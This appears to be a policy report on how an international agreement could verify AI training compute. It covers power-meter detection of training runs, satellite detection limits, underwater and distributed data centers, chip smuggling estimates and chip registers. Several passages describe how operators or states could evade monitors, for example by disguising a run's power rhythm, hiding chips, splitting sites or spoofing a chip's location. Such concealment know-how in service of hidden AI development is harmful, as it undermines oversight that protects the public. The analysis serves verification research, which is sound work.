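The beat in a real training run drifts. Every round has to wait for the slowest chip, and an overheated chip or a congested network can change the pace for hours. The researchers therefore adapted a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a signal as its frequency changes. It divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency, compared with the typical frequency in that frame. It then searches for the path through the frames with the highest score:

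score = (total signal strength along the path − penalty for jumps in frequency) ÷ number of frames

A training run scores highly because the path can follow the beat without jumping much. The researchers set the alarm at a score that a site without a large training run would exceed only 1% of the time. When the operator did not try to hide the run and the meter took at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of training runs.

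The researchers also simulated operators who knew how the detector worked and tried to evade it. Since a large run lasts for days or months, monitors can combine many five-minute periods. The test turns each period's score into a number that averages 1 when no large run is under way, multiplies these numbers together, and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. If the periods are independent, the chance of a false alarm stays below one in a thousand however long the monitors watch. Within a day, the method caught at least 87% of the hidden runs. About one run in seven escaped when operators used the most effective disguise the researchers found. In small-scale experiments, that disguise required 93% more compute to reach the same result.

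With these figures, the likelihood ratio between training and inference is 0.87 ÷ 0.001, or 870. That is far better than the cooling plant's ratio of 1, if it holds at a real site. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from real sites because data center owners keep them private. They took their model of training from published work on power use, but they had to build their model of inference themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. If real inference is more rhythmic than their model of it, honest operators will set off more false alarms.

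Some ordinary work probably does look like training to the meter, which detects a periodic schedule, "not training itself". Processing a large batch of test questions, for example, can follow a similar cycle. A slow cycle found in the power draw of a single A100 came from the chip's own power control. Monitors could learn to recognise such sources at each site, but they would need access to its hardware.

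Even a correct alarm would often be caused by permitted training. An agreement might allow small training runs, or allow some companies to train large models under supervision, and their chips would produce the same kind of beat. The beat is as likely from harmless training as from dangerous training, so the likelihood ratio is still 1. The meter can show that an operator who declared only inference is doing something else, which is valuable under an agreement that restricts training, but it can't show what the model is learning. Kimpson and colleagues also say that power readings give only a weak limit on how much computing a determined operator has done.

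The meter also would not find an undeclared site. Monitors have to install it, protect it from tampering and know what the operator claims to be running, so they need the operator's consent or the legal power to insist. It is more like the laboratory test for smallpox than the rash, because somebody has to find the patient before taking a specimen. The meter also has nothing to detect once training is over. When Anthropic's staff use Model 2 to write code, the chips are doing inference, just as they are when someone asks a chatbot for a recipe.

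## How small a facility can still be found

Monitors can use a power meter only at a site they have already found. Supporters of the views above disagree about how small a site can be before monitors start to miss it.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider what an outsider could still notice about facilities of 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100e. They assume about 1 kilowatt per chip, so the facilities draw roughly 10 MW, 1 MW and 0.1 MW. Even the largest is small for the industry. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists one Google site in Nebraska at about 199,000 H100e and 237 MW of IT power.

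### What shows at each size

A facility with 10,000 H100e sheds its heat through rows of cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant. Such equipment is seldom worth buying for facilities below 5 to 10 MW. The computers need only about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. In a 2018 American survey, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. An array of tall towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough to investigate.

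The builders of a facility with 1,000 H100e would probably choose air-cooled chillers, long boxes that sit on the roof or next to the building. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices use the same machines. Central chillers serve 3% of American commercial buildings, which hold 19% of the floor space. Such chillers are also hard to see clearly. The Federation of American Scientists notes that their small fans usually show up only in images with a resolution better than 30 centimetres.

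A facility with 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Its outdoor cooling units look like ordinary air conditioning, and 43% of American commercial buildings have packaged units of that kind.

The 3% figure applies to both cooling towers on smaller buildings and central chillers, so it doesn't explain why the 10 MW facility is easier to find. The facility stands out because its cooling equipment is too big for the building. Ordinary commercial buildings often have small packaged towers on the roof, while the data center needs a tall array on the ground. A chiller plant big enough for 1,000 H100e would look normal on a mid-size building. The survey didn't cover buildings outside the United States, where what looks normal may differ.

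Electricity records also become less useful as facilities get smaller. A data center draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. At 10 MW, the electricity company would notice such a customer, but smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 MW. At 1 MW, the steady customers include large hospitals and cold stores, and at 0.1 MW there are far too many steady customers to check. Monitors also need the electricity company's cooperation, which a hostile government could block.

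Whether it matters that monitors miss a small facility depends on what an agreement forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set a strict limit on training compute. One sets it at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. At the efficiency assumed earlier, each facility would reach those limits in roughly the following times:

| Facility | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
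|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 month | 9–10 months | 80 years |
| 100 H100e | 9–10 months | 8 years | 800 years |

Monitors who could find every site above 10 MW would have little trouble enforcing a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. They couldn't enforce a limit of 10²⁴ by searching for buildings, because a shipping container full of chips could exceed it within a year. But the 10²⁷ limit offers less protection, especially as algorithms improve.

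### The evidence for the 10 MW limit

The figure of 10 MW comes largely from a single test. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published a classifier for finding data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 MW in the available sample and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW).

Four sites are too few to show that small data centers are undetectable. A classifier that could find half of them would miss all four one time in sixteen. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the results are as consistent with a detection limit of 4 MW as with one of 10 MW.

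The perfect score above 10 MW is hard to interpret too, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many large sites the sample contained. If there were ten, a classifier that finds three-quarters of such sites would have found all ten about one time in eighteen. They don't give a false-alarm rate either, and a program that labelled every large building a data center would also have scored perfectly.

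Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW figure comes from one analysis of public information. They say it shows that detection is possible at that size but doesn't establish the smallest site that anyone could find. Intelligence agencies, they add, may be able to find smaller ones. The economics of cooling give the figure some independent support, because large cooling towers stop being worthwhile below about the same size.

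The Federation of American Scientists is less optimistic and considers satellite images best suited to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller data centers can occupy existing buildings that lack distinctive features. It calls automated detection "primarily conceptual" at present, since a program would need many training images and would still have trouble distinguishing data centers from other industrial buildings.

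Clymer's results don't necessarily contradict this. Monitors looking for a covert project would have to pick out a data center from all the buildings in a country, which is harder than recognising one in a picture of it. If in practice they could find only sites larger than 50 MW, they could miss one with 50,000 H100e, which could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about six days.

At least for a government, buying the images would probably be easier than interpreting them all and repeating the work every few months. The Federation of American Scientists gives commercial prices starting at about $15 per square kilometre. At that price, a complete set of images of the United States would cost about $150 million, though sharper images would cost more.

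A facility under a fixed limit in megawatts can also hold more computing power as chips improve. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to grow to 904,000 H100e and 395 MW of IT power by the third quarter of 2028. 10 MW supports about 8,400 H100e at the site's present ratio of computing to power, and would support nearly 23,000 at the projected ratio.

### How many innocent sites for each real one

Monitors could catch more small sites by investigating anything faintly suspicious, but they would have to inspect many more innocent ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide exceeded 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 exceeded 0.1 MW. The range for sites above 10 MW is probably too low, because it leaves out some company-owned and Chinese sites.

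Suppose that one data center in each group hosts a covert project. Suppose also that monitors have a detector that always flags a covert project but also flags 5% of innocent sites. The number of innocent sites they have to inspect for each real one is:

innocent sites × false-alarm rate ÷ (real sites × sensitivity)

Above 10 MW, there would be between 17 and 66 innocent sites to inspect, which a well-funded inspectorate could visit in a year. Above 0.1 MW, there would be between 500 and 1,500. If the detector picked up only half of the covert projects at the smaller sites, monitors would have to make 1,000 to 3,000 fruitless inspections for each project they found.

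Even these figures are too favourable, because they assume that the covert project is in a building that monitors already know to be a data center. If the owner has disguised the data center as something else, monitors have to search ordinary buildings as well. The United States alone has several million commercial buildings, so the 3% with central chillers number more than 100,000. At a 5% false-alarm rate, inspectors would have to visit more than 5,000 of them.

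The detector would need a false-alarm rate of 0.25% to produce only 50 false alarms among 20,000 sites. Two tests with false-alarm rates of 5% each could achieve this together if their errors were independent and monitors inspected only the sites that both flagged. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining satellite images with electricity records for this reason. But the errors would often coincide. A cold store, for example, has large outdoor cooling units and draws power steadily. Requiring two alarms would also let more covert projects through. If each test independently caught 90% of them, only 81% would set off both.

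A detector's false-alarm rate is also hard to measure, because doing so requires sites confirmed not to run AI. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) uses a statistical model to pick out AI data centers from public information about their infrastructure. The training data included sites with public evidence of AI, but no reliable list of sites without AI was available, because a company may not have disclosed what it is running. The paper therefore uses the model to find groups of sites in which AI is more common than average, and doesn't treat its output as a verdict on any one site.

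Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can tell AI data centers from others, but they suggest that heat images might help show which buildings are data centers in use, because the chips run constantly and may keep the building within a narrow range of temperatures all day.

### Sites that somebody is trying to hide

All of these estimates assume that the owner hasn't tried to hide the site. If the owner has, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e, though they think the larger size would be difficult to hide. They also say concealment needs much more study.

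*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines the seabed as an unusual hiding place. An underwater data center is a set of sealed capsules in the sea, with a cable running to the shore. Seawater cools the capsules, so there are no chillers or cooling towers, and Epoch AI's method of measuring cooling equipment would not work.

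Underwater data centers exist, but only on a small scale. Microsoft ran a capsule of 864 servers off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, and it drew 240 kilowatts. The study considers a training run on the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips, which would need 150 to 200 megawatts, at least 600 times as much.

Outsiders would have trouble noticing such a site once it was running. In most coastal waters, its heat would warm the surface by less than the natural variation in temperature. Its transformers would hum, but ships, wind farms and pumping stations produce sound at the same frequencies. Monitors would probably have to put listening equipment inside the country's territorial waters, and even then they might need sonar to identify the source.

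Building the site would be much more conspicuous. The capsules are pressure vessels, and the researchers assume that only 20 to 30 shipyards in the world could make them. They estimate that there are about 60 cable-laying ships, and that perhaps 20 to 30 of these could lay the necessary power cables. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can help to identify any that stop broadcasting. This evidence appears only during construction, so monitors could miss a site finished before an agreement began.

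Repairs would keep drawing attention to the site. When Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 H100s would stop about every half hour. Technicians often have to clean or reconnect parts by hand, so an underwater site would need frequent visits by ship or a very large number of spare connections. Microsoft's underwater servers failed only about an eighth as often as comparable ones on land, but they contained no GPUs, and a sealed capsule would not prevent the faults in optical links that disrupt large training runs.

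Teague and colleagues conclude that only a well-resourced state could train a frontier model underwater, and only with great expense and delay. This is only partly reassuring, because one reason they consider the seabed unlikely is that a data center would be easier to hide underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building. They think monitors might have a better chance of detecting a land site than an underwater one once it was running, but its construction would attract much less notice.

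Scher and Thiergart point out that governments already have several ways of detecting underground construction. But the sensors have to be near the suspected site, so Koopmanschap and Barten think they can help confirm a suspicion but are of little use in a wider search.

### Training split among many sites

Distributed training might also let a developer avoid having one conspicuous site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes a large company that links its own data centers from a community that pools its computers over the internet.

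Linking large data centers does little to hide a project. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a developer might spread a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites. The sites would average more than 800 MW, so monitors could find any of them about as easily as they find today's largest data centers.

Training over the internet could use much smaller sites, but so far it has produced only modest models. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the largest such run. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey from June, also identified none larger. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. On average, about 17 participants were contributing to the training at any one time.

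Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the total was about 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. One building with 10,000 H100s could do the same work in about 33 hours. On standard tests, the model did roughly as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

Training runs over the internet are still much smaller than those in the largest data centers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest internet runs had used about 0.1% of the compute behind frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* still put the largest successful run at about 0.1% of frontier scale.

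The compute used for training over the internet had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both rates continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen before 2030, because the organisers would have trouble assembling enough hardware. The growth may already have slowed, since Covenant-72B used no more compute than the top of the range that Epoch AI gave for the largest internet runs in December 2025.

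Such networks could become large enough to matter even if they don't catch up. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. Epoch AI calculates that a training network of that size could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, twice the threshold in the EU's AI Act. It concludes that training over the internet limits how far governments can regulate models through rules that depend on large data centers.

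Consumer hardware can also be used for training. *Agora* (2026) reports a 40-day run in which 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics chips, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. By the same rule, that took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly an eighteenth as much as Covenant-72B. Training a frontier model this way would attract attention. Astral Codex Ten cites an estimate from Plan A that doing so would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers.

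According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), splitting a training run across smaller sites could get around rules that apply only above a certain site size, but it would cost more and expose the project to more potential informants and inspections.

Covenant-72B, one of the public runs, let anyone with suitable hardware join, and at least 70 participants contributed in total. A covert project couldn't advertise for volunteers, so it would have to get the chips itself.

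## How much computing is already unaccounted for, and what it could do

A covert project could hold back chips it already owns, or buy more through intermediaries who conceal the destination. Either way, manufacturers would already have sold the chips, so outsiders can put a rough upper limit on the supply by adding up sales and subtracting the chips whose owners they know.

Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, which could attribute 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to a particular company. The data centers on Epoch AI's map held only about 15% of the total at the time, though the map has since grown to cover 46%. Koopmanschap and Barten write of "chips", but their numbers fit Epoch AI's other totals best if the unit is H100 equivalents (H100e), a measure of computing power.

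### Why an unknown owner is not a hidden cluster

Chinese companies, which Epoch AI counts as one group, own 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million H100e. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. According to the notes to Epoch AI's ownership database, these include small cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses that want their own hardware, and research bodies such as the US national laboratories.

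One of those cloud companies, CoreWeave, has 850 MW of data center capacity in operation. Epoch AI thinks CoreWeave probably owned more computing than xAI at the end of 2025. Since xAI had roughly 660,000 H100e at that point, CoreWeave, which operates openly, could alone account for a fifth of the 3.36 million H100e. Some of the other chips were probably not running yet, because Epoch AI usually counts a chip when its maker delivers it to the first customer, often a server assembler.

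Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They suggest this as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The figure is a guess about what a fuller search would find, and it is probably too high for a single cluster, because there is no evidence that the missing chips are all in one place.

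But the bound could also be too low, because a known owner can hide its own chips. Epoch AI's ownership figures don't follow individual chips or record the country each one is in. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI. If one of them had moved 50,000 chips to a secret building, that figure would have stayed the same.

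A chip's owner is often not its user, either. When OpenAI rents chips from Microsoft, the database lists them under Microsoft. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI computing. Renting chips abroad is generally legal, and even a perfect register of owners would not show what a Chinese developer was doing with the chips it rented.

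### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many chips smugglers had moved there by the end of 2025. It counts both the chips diverted from the legal supply chain outside China and the chips resold inside China. The two counts should give about the same total, because a smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain before someone in China can take delivery of it, usually through a reseller.

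To estimate diversion, Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and investigative journalism, which covered about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Nearly 90% of that computing came from two cases. In one, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The other concerned Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that appeared to have about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centers than it had imported. Epoch AI reduced the total because courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China, then scaled it up to include undetected smuggling.

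That last step depends on the detection rate, the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI used a median of 25%, with a 90% interval of 10 to 80% (a footnote gives the upper end as 60%). Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so Epoch AI drew on the rates it cites for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects investigators to detect a larger share of smuggled chips than of some other illicit goods, because catching a repeat offender also exposes the earlier deals.

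A simplified calculation shows how much the total depends on the guessed detection rate. Suppose 150,000 of the alleged H100e really reached China. The true total is then 600,000 if investigators detect 25% of smuggling, 1.5 million if they detect 10%, and less than 190,000 if they detect 80%. Epoch AI's full diversion model gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so uncertainty about detection could account for nearly all of that range. Even a 25% detection rate would be far better than smallpox reporting in Bangladesh before the eradication programme, when officials heard of fewer than 5% of cases.

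The resale estimate uses journalists' reports from inside China, where selling the chips is legal and sellers look for customers openly. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. Both numbers are very uncertain. For 2025, Epoch AI allowed for 20 to 200 sellers and generally assumed that each sold about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers. The result was 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

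Epoch AI then averaged the two estimates, giving more weight to diversion, and got 660,000 H100e with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI computing. The combined interval is narrower than either original interval because averaging independent estimates tends to cancel their errors. But these two estimates share some sources, so the real uncertainty is probably wider.

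Earlier estimates were somewhat lower. The think tank CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, and the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100e by the end of 2025. These figures lend Epoch AI's estimate less support than independent estimates would, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI based much of its resale model on CNAS's model.

Customs records provide a separate check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If the difference were all smuggled chips at the prices in the Supermicro case, about 180,000 H100e would have passed through Malaysia alone. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it, because countries'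 trade statistics often differ for innocent reasons.

### What the documents show directly

C4ADS (2026), a report from a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, counted only chips explicitly mentioned in government or trade records. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. They bought the chips as part of much larger contracts and through companies without the usual credentials. The report also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China.

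At the universities' price of about $30,000 a chip, those shipments would have contained around 450 chips. All the chips C4ADS documented would then be about a thousandth of the 466,000 in Epoch AI's median estimate. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, and a search limited to a few sets of records would miss most smuggling. Still, the larger estimate depends heavily on a few big allegations and an assumed detection rate.

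The evidence on those big cases has changed since Epoch AI published its study in April. Grunewald reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and that an audit by Nvidia found only about 86,000. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, but it hasn't said how many it found there. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia claimed to have visited said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Nvidia is right, one of the two largest cases in Epoch AI's study involved little or no smuggling, a possibility Epoch AI already allowed for in its model.

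Other reports suggest the estimate may be too low. Grunewald cites an account that about 240,000 banned chips were shipped into China, according to two people who know an intermediary. That is more than the total in Epoch AI's database of allegations, though nobody knows how much the account overlaps with the Megaspeed case.

Data center capacity can sometimes show that paperwork is false. In the Supermicro case, a Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would have needed more than 100 MW of data center capacity. All of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts. An investigator who knew both numbers would have had good reason to doubt that the servers were staying in Thailand, even without finding any of them.

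Nvidia calls chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Smuggled chips make up a third of China's supply, so the description is a poor one there, though it may be fair for their 3% share of the world's supply.

### What the missing chips could do

Suppose that somebody put 660,000 H100e in one place and used them for a 90-day training run. At the rate assumed earlier, about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, they would perform:

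660,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP

With 8-bit arithmetic, which H100s can do twice as fast, the total could approach 4 × 10²⁷.

Published estimates put the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundredth as much. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a quarter as much. If training compute at the frontier has continued to grow about fivefold a year, a run of this size would be close in size to the runs that produced the best models of mid-2026. It would also exceed every compute limit in the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare.

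A cluster that large would be hard to hide. It would need nearly 800 MW of IT power at the Omaha site's ratio of power to computing, and it would cost about $30 billion at Epoch AI's rate. It would be almost half the size of Colossus 2. The owner would have to divide the chips among about 66 sites to keep each one near the size at which satellite surveillance may start to fail, and would have to connect the sites well enough to train one model.

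Many of the smuggled chips seem to have gone to separate buyers. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. The next table shows what different numbers of chips could do in 90 days if they were H100s or equivalent.

| Chips in one place | FLOP in 90 days | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 300 H100e (a typical order) | 9 × 10²³ | Twice Covenant-72B |
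| 2,000 H100e (a large order) | 6 × 10²⁴ | A third of GPT-4 |
| 111,000 H100e (the chips missing from Megaspeed's first audit) | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | Two-thirds of Grok 4 |
| 660,000 H100e (Epoch AI's median) | 2 × 10²⁷ | Four Grok 4s |

If every buyer had 300 chips, the 660,000 H100e would be spread among 2,200 owners. To train one model together, the owners would have to connect their chips over the internet, and no known training run done that way has come close to this scale. The owners also have their own uses for the chips. A government could buy or seize the chips, but it would have to deal with hundreds or thousands of owners, any of whom might reveal the effort, and then build somewhere to put them.

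The chips may not be so scattered. The sellers describe small orders, but the indictments and audits describe tens of thousands of chips passing through one company, and outsiders often don't know where such a shipment ended up. Rental can also bring chips back together. According to Chinese financing documents that Grunewald cites, Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers in China from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

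Chinese developers have apparently used some restricted chips to build their AI models. *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that researchers found "fingerprints" of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in the models. These traces alone would not prove smuggling, since the developer might have rented the chips in another country.

### How much a state could hide before an agreement

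Smuggled chips give some idea of what a state could conceal from an agreement, but a state could also set chips aside in advance. *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is the full version of Plan A, the scenario of a US-Chinese inspection agreement. It estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, begun a year before the deal, could obtain 0.1 to 1.4% of the world's AI computing (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, though American officials might still have strong suspicions. The estimate assumes that these officials also do their part well.

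Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, gives a slightly more cautious estimate in Astral Codex Ten. He says investigators could track down 98.5% of existing chips, partly from the size of the big data centers and partly from the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC. He assumes China would hide the remaining 1.5%.

Plan A projects about 200 million H100e worldwide at the start of 2029, roughly ten times the total at the end of 2025. A share of 0.1 to 1.4% would then be 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, the covert project has about 500,000.

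Epoch AI's estimate for smuggling, 3% of the world's stock, is more than twice the top of Plan A's range. The two don't necessarily conflict, because smugglers had several years and sold to many buyers, whereas Plan A estimates what one effort could gather and hide from investigators with access to sales records. The 660,000 H100e already in China would also be only 0.3% of the expected total in 2029. But the comparison suggests that the lower end of Plan A's range depends on much better enforcement than the United States has managed so far.

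### Why so small a share might not be decisive

Plan A argues that a covert project would probably progress slowly because it would have too little compute. About half of the 200 million H100e would go to AI research, 200 times what the covert project would have. The project would also have only about a thirtieth of the compute that a single leading company had just before the deal. Its researchers could test fewer ideas and train only smaller models.

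The plan tries to widen this gap. Legal developers would improve their models mainly by adding chips, which a covert team can't copy. The rules would slow progress in algorithms, because a covert team could copy that. Monitors would also watch how people use the legal models, so the team would have trouble secretly getting help from those models. Alexander reports that the group calculated the hidden chips would take "somewhere north of a decade" to produce a decisive strategic advantage.

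The paper estimates a chance of around 10% that such a project would build AI better than top human experts before 2040 without anyone detecting it. It puts the chance that the deal will have collapsed or badly weakened by then at about 50%.

Leaked algorithms could shorten the decade. Plan A requires developers to publish their research so that everyone can check what they are doing, and it accepts that a covert project would learn of any new discovery immediately. It proposes steering companies towards advances that are harder to copy, such as huge collections of training tasks or methods that work only at large scale.

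In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one critic expects researchers to find and publish an algorithm that can make AI superhuman on modest hardware. The critic would restrict advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearance and keep Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories at all times. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then have the algorithm, and that governments are best placed to run it in secret. The critic replied that the main benefit of secrecy would be delay.

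Another commenter thought such a discovery unlikely because about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues found much the same. But even a 10 MW site would get most of those gains, and a project with 500,000 H100e would be about 50 times bigger than such a site.

A more basic objection is that danger may depend on how much computing a project has, regardless of its share of the world's total. At 40% utilisation, 500,000 H100e would perform about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year, enough to train Grok 4 about a dozen times. If algorithms improved by only 1.5 times a year, the slowed rate used earlier, then after ten years the same chips could do what would have taken 29 million H100e at the start.

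One reader compared Plan A with *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the same group, in which a fictional company uses about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP to develop its most powerful AI. The covert project could perform that many operations in a little over six years. It would probably take longer than that, because the fictional company also had far more computing for experiments and advanced AI to help with them. Even so, the comparison makes "north of a decade" seem less certain.

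Another reader noted that by one estimate a human brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. An H100 does roughly the same, so 500,000 of them would match the arithmetic of half a million brains if somebody knew how to program them. One of Plan A's defenders answered that people have long tried and failed to design brain-like systems, and that sudden discoveries that work with far less compute than frontier systems use seem to be rare. But that record comes from human researchers, and in Plan A's later years enormous numbers of AI systems as capable as top human experts would be doing research.

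Whether share or quantity matters more depends on what people fear. If they fear that China will overpower its rivals, its share is the better guide, because those rivals would have much stronger AI to defend themselves with. If they fear that somebody will build a system nobody can control, a rival's larger stock of chips may not help. A small share is also less reassuring under a stricter agreement. The paper concedes that in a full shutdown, with no legal AI advancing, even 100,000 hidden chips might give their owner a strategic advantage.

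Members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and they still describe their uncertainty as substantial. They think such projects would be much more dangerous if the deal began after AI had automated much of AI research. A late start would also give a state longer to prepare, but the estimate of 0.1 to 1.4% assumes that the state began setting chips aside only a year in advance.

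## Whether chip records, informants and inspections can replace a visible sign

Nobody could have controlled smallpox by counting the virus at its source, because it multiplied in every new patient. AI chips don't multiply, so if inspectors recorded every chip as it left the factory and tracked where it went, they wouldn't need to recognise the building that housed it.

### Following chips from the factory

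According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the supply chain for these chips depends on a few companies. TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a small number of plants could therefore follow each new chip through manufacture, testing and packaging to a monitored data center. A factory that refused to admit them would have to stop production.

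Chip tracking has no minimum facility size, unlike satellite surveillance. A shipping container with a hundred chips in it may look ordinary from above, but each chip would still have a factory record, and inspectors could demand to see it. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that tracking gets somewhat harder as dangerous AI needs fewer chips, because a thief can then divert a smaller part of a shipment. Eventually a secret factory making cruder chips might be able to supply enough. They expect hidden data centers to become a problem first, because a chip factory would be larger and easier to find than the data center it supplied.

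Tracking also needs China's cooperation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that China's own supply chain already produces some notable AI chips.

The main gap is chips already sold, perhaps a million of which would remain untraced. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a million chips will fall from 5% of the total to less than 1% within two years. But Scher and colleagues, among others, think the number of unmonitored chips matters as well as their share. AI chips typically last only a few years, so a hidden stock would shrink if its owner couldn't replace them, though better algorithms could offset some of the lost computing power.

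Monitors also have to check that recorded chips stay where they should be. Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to do this. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras, which they could do immediately if governments let them in. Alternatively, a chip could prove its location by answering messages from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server receives the reply within 4 milliseconds of sending its message, the chip must be within 600 kilometres. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, but anyone who extracts the key can answer from another device in the right place. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips able to withstand covert tampering by a state would take two to five years to develop.

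### A register of every cluster above 16 chips

Scher and colleagues propose making owners declare chips that have already been sold. Their draft agreement, led by the United States and China, covers any linked set of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each country would have 120 days to submit a register of the location, type and number of chips in every such cluster, with serial numbers where available. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, but only in monitored buildings. Governments would have to give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

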